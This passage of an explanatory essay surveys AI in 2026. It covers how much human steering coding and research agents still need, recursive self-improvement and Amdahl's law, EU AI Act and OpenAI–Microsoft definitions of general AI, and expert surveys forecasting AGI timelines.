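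Narrow systems also remain in heavy use. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It also employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. The example supports the specialist forecast for tasks such as measuring an organ on a scan, which stay the same from year to year and which a hospital has to validate. It also shows that automating many parts of a job does not necessarily reduce the number of people who do it.

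Many newer specialised systems are adaptations of general ones, as Drexler came to expect. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命* describes a model that Google trained on about a trillion tokens of internal material, including code reviews and records of how engineers fixed errors. In a blind trial with 29,000 Google developers, tasks took 23% fewer exchanges with this model than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its code was more likely to remain in place two weeks later. Google also runs narrower tools, such as Smart Paste, which adjusts copied code to fit its new surroundings and accounts for more than 1% of all new code at the company. Google DeepMind lists separate models for video, music, interactive worlds and robots beside its general Gemini models, and the one for robots is called Gemini Robotics.

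### How much steering AI still needs

AI that works without direction should be easiest to find at AI companies, which have the best models, expert staff and a strong incentive to automate. Google DeepMind published figures on this in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* explains that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's code, but only 11.9% of code changes in September involved minimal human input. A person had to steer or directly contribute to the other 88% or so. In research, agents ran experiments and examined the results, while people set the goals and decided which ideas to build on.

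The 88% is good evidence for the tool forecast, but it covers very different situations. An engineer who rewrites half of the code and one who redirects the agent with a single sentence both count as steering. The figure also depends on company rules and habits as well as on what the model could do alone. And 11.9% is a substantial share for a company of Google's size, though one month's figure cannot show how fast that share is growing.

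AI can also speed up progress considerably while humans steer it. In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant AI that helps people build its successors, and Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that he considers human oversight essential. At Anthropic, Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May, and the evaluation group METR estimated that a year's improvement in benchmark scores would previously have taken two years. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty,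 and that Anthropic had commissioned the study and redacted the most useful evidence. Narayanan's September note cites Anthropic's own chart, in which the highest level of automation was still at 0%.

An experiment suggests what the people still contribute. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) asked researchers with unpublished papers for the research questions behind two of them. They gave each question to an AI agent, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When the agents' own automated reviews found serious faults, they added caveats instead of changing course. They finished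 with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The harness may also have contributed to the poor result, since it affects how an agent plans its time and uses criticism. The result still fits Google DeepMind's report that its people continue to choose research directions and decide when to abandon them.

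How much this matters depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Kirgis and colleagues apply to research. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does half of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, because people still need the same time for the other half. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, research goes about nine times as fast. As long as people do a tenth of the work, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. This limit disappears if AI takes over that tenth too. Narayanan would regulate this closed loop, in which AI does all of the work. In his note, he quotes OpenAI's view that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

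The non-mammal forecast has held up best, though it was also the safest. The agents that now write most of the code at Google and Anthropic can handle a wide range of tasks, but people choose their projects, and the agents retain little of what they learn on the job unless a harness stores it or a developer trains a new version. The forecast may not hold indefinitely, because researchers are working on lasting learning and on robots, but commercial success has not depended on either.

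### Where law and contracts draw the line

Legislators and companies have had to decide what counts as general before researchers agree. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, and defines one as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products. The definition covers a model however the developer sells it, but excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

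Since "significant generality" is vague, the European Commission added a numerical guideline in July 2025. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Developers can estimate the number of operations as

6 × parameters × word-pieces of training data

The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion word-pieces of training data, took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, which is above the threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it places further duties on the developer. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at nearly 4 × 10²⁵, exceeds this higher threshold.

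The computing power used to train a model is a better measure of the effort that went into it than of its breadth, so the Commission allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. A compute threshold can also miss a general-purpose model, because a small model can acquire broad abilities with little computing power by training on the output of a larger one. The definition still has a clear advantage over most definitions of AGI, because officials can apply it to existing products. It does not require a model to match people, choose its own goals, learn after release or have a mind. By this standard, companies have been selling general-purpose AI for years.

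OpenAI and Microsoft tried to define where AGI begins. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it got access to technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft could therefore have lost its rights to the most valuable models if the board declared AGI. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle a dispute over so much money. According to The Information, a technology news site, the companies agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a chess program would count as AGI if it were profitable enough, and a system that could do every human job might not count if it had no customers.

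In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel had confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies removed the condition that tied these payments to AGI. The payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far OpenAI's technology advances. They were therefore unaffected when OpenAI suggested, five months after the change, that AGI might have arrived.

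## What experts expect

Researchers have polled experts about human-level AI since the early 1970s, long before OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to rely on an expert panel. The polls usually ask when machines will match people at most kinds of work. Some have also asked what part brain research would play.

### The routes experts expected

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to building it, and people could tick as many as they liked. The last column of the table compares the respondents' answers with how developers built LLMs.

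| Approach | Share who ticked it | Part it played in LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Minor |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Early inspiration |
| Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine modules for memory, reasoning and so on | 42.0% | Little in the models themselves |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Central |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | Central |
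| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Central |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | None |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% | Arguably the transformer, from 2017 |
| Whole-brain emulation | 29.0% | None |

The experts saw promise in neural networks, the route that progress took, but cognitive science, the study of minds and brains, ranked slightly higher, with about 14 more people ticking it. Some answered carelessly, since 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" but only 4% said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%.

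Among people who had attended a conference on AGI, 46% chose whole-brain emulation as an approach to high-level machine intelligence, while none of the most-cited AI researchers did. The conference group also expected such intelligence sooner, with a median date of 2040 for an even chance, against 2050 for the most-cited researchers. But Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

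The question also did not measure how many people held the engineering claim, because someone who ticks neuroscience as a major contributor may still think that engineers could manage without it. One respondent wrote in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that success could come from reverse-engineering the brain or from invention, and recommended trying both.

The sample was also unusual, with 107 computer scientists and only three respondents from biology, physiology or neuroscience. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), just 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, and the largest group, 72, came from the AGI conference. Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether sceptics were staying away, but only three answered,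 which is too few to tell.

Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where the organisers asked the audience when we would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough "to create machine simulation of human thought". Of the 89 people who voted, 6% said we already did, 22% said within 25 years and 21% within 50 years. The other half chose either "within the next 100 years or more" or "never".

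That is strong support for the sceptics' view of neuroscience, at least among AI researchers of the time. But the question was worded as if simulation required understanding first, which is the point in dispute. It was also about human thought, so a voter who chose "never" could still have expected machines to do most human work by other means.

### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses, about two thirds from academics and a fifth from students. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

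A respondent counted in this figure could still have expected AGI within a few years from a new method, though people often cite the figure as evidence that experts doubt AGI will come. The respondents' prediction is also hard to check, because nobody specified what counted as a current approach. AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models were appearing. Today's agents combine larger models with reasoning training, software tools and better harnesses, and people might disagree about whether that is scaling up or something new.

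Among respondents who took the survey's questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* summarises the same survey as a call for heavy use of this older kind of AI. A few months later, Gemini Deep Think wrote olympiad proofs in ordinary language, which counts against the estimate, at least for mathematics. However, today's agents also write programs and use proof checkers.

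The survey's questions on embodiment came closer to the idea of a mammal-like mind. Nearly 150 people (about 31% of respondents) chose to answer them. Three quarters of these agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, and 80% thought it helpful to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy, which is a much weaker claim than that it is necessary. AAAI acknowledges that people interested in the subject were more likely to choose this part of the survey. According to the report's chapter on embodiment, there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that perform at human level or beyond.

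O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They invited about 99,500 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, or roughly 4%. Asked whether AGI "is inevitable", 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey did not define AGI or specify a date, so the result is compatible with AAAI's. A researcher could consistently believe that AGI is inevitable, that it is a century away and that current methods will not produce it. Opinions about AGI were associated with other attitudes, such as concern about hype, which was the main worry of 10% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable but only 2% of those who thought it was.

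### How the wording changes the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how the wording of a question affects experts' forecasts. It reports a survey from autumn 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. One question was about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about when all occupations would be fully automatable, so that machines could be built to do any of them better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

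Grace and colleagues also asked for forecasts in two forms. Half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Milestone and form of question | Year with an even chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents supply the years | About 2040 |
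| Every task, respondents supply the probabilities | About 2057 |
| Every task, both forms combined | 2047 |
| All occupations, both forms combined | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations makes little sense, since an occupation consists of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the same series, found a similar gap. Its 352 respondents expected machines to manage every task by about 2061, but put the automation of all labour 122 years away.

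Grace and colleagues do not know why answers about occupations differed from answers about tasks. Respondents were first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about these jobs may have made them more cautious about all occupations. Some may have ignored the instruction about adoption. Others may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, part of the gap reflects the difference between broad mental ability and a mammal's ability to cope with the physical world, but the survey was not designed to separate the two.

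### Errors in both directions

Early forecasts were mostly too optimistic. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom report that 17% chose 20 years, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. The 20-year forecast was wrong, as Herbert Simon's had been.

More recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI's progress. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in less than three years. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing or mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

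They also got the order wrong. They expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home after 17 years, and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal after 22. AI now proves such theorems, while robots still often fail at simple chores in unfamiliar homes. They made this mistake more than thirty years after Moravec's paradox was described, so even AI researchers find it hard to judge which human abilities are difficult for machines.

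Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting. Some well-known researchers also declined to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and refused because many seemed to assume that AI threatens human existence. If others declined for the same reason, the answers about risk could be skewed, but the effect on the predicted dates is less clear.

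### Forecasts from 2026

The most careful recent forecasts come from a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also includes "superforecasters", whom a forecasting company selected for their accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. That accuracy does not guarantee good judgement about technology decades ahead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons, which is far more thought than most polls get.

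The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from 20 April to 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
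- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert gave a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

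A forecaster who gave both of the median expert answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and would not reach even odds until some time between 2050 and 2065. This milestone is much harder than Müller and Bostrom's, which required only typical performance in most professions. A single profession that was hard to automate could delay the milestone for years after AI had taken over most office work.

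On the other hand, the panel may be underestimating the speed of progress. The same survey asked experts to predict the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, which METR measures by how long the tasks take human experts. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the expected increase had come within three weeks. The panel also answered before AI's successes in mathematics and unfamiliar games later that year.

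*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks when individual forecasters expect AGI to arrive. In 2023 and 2024 they generally moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they moved them later. All those who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. These swings suggest that forecasts depend heavily on how impressive the latest models are.

None of these dates is a forecast of a mammal-like general mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work and does not require a system to have goals of its own. A panelist could answer 2050 and still believe that nobody will ever build a machine that lives like a squirrel.

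Anthropic's staff expect more of AI by 2030 than the US public does, according to surveys the company ran in August 2026 and published in October. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the 1,334 staff who responded expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 US adults. A further survey of 7,613 adults in September put the public figure at 44%. Staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

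The two groups disagreed much less about the present. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, against 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public said that AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

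Anthropic's staff may expect faster progress because they see new models first. They also work for a company whose value depends on that progress, and people who doubt it are less likely to apply there. Experience with AI seems to explain part of the difference. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to handle at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, twice the share among those who had never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, 96% did. Even if the staff are right about a Nobel-level discovery, a system could make one at a person's request without remembering it the next day.
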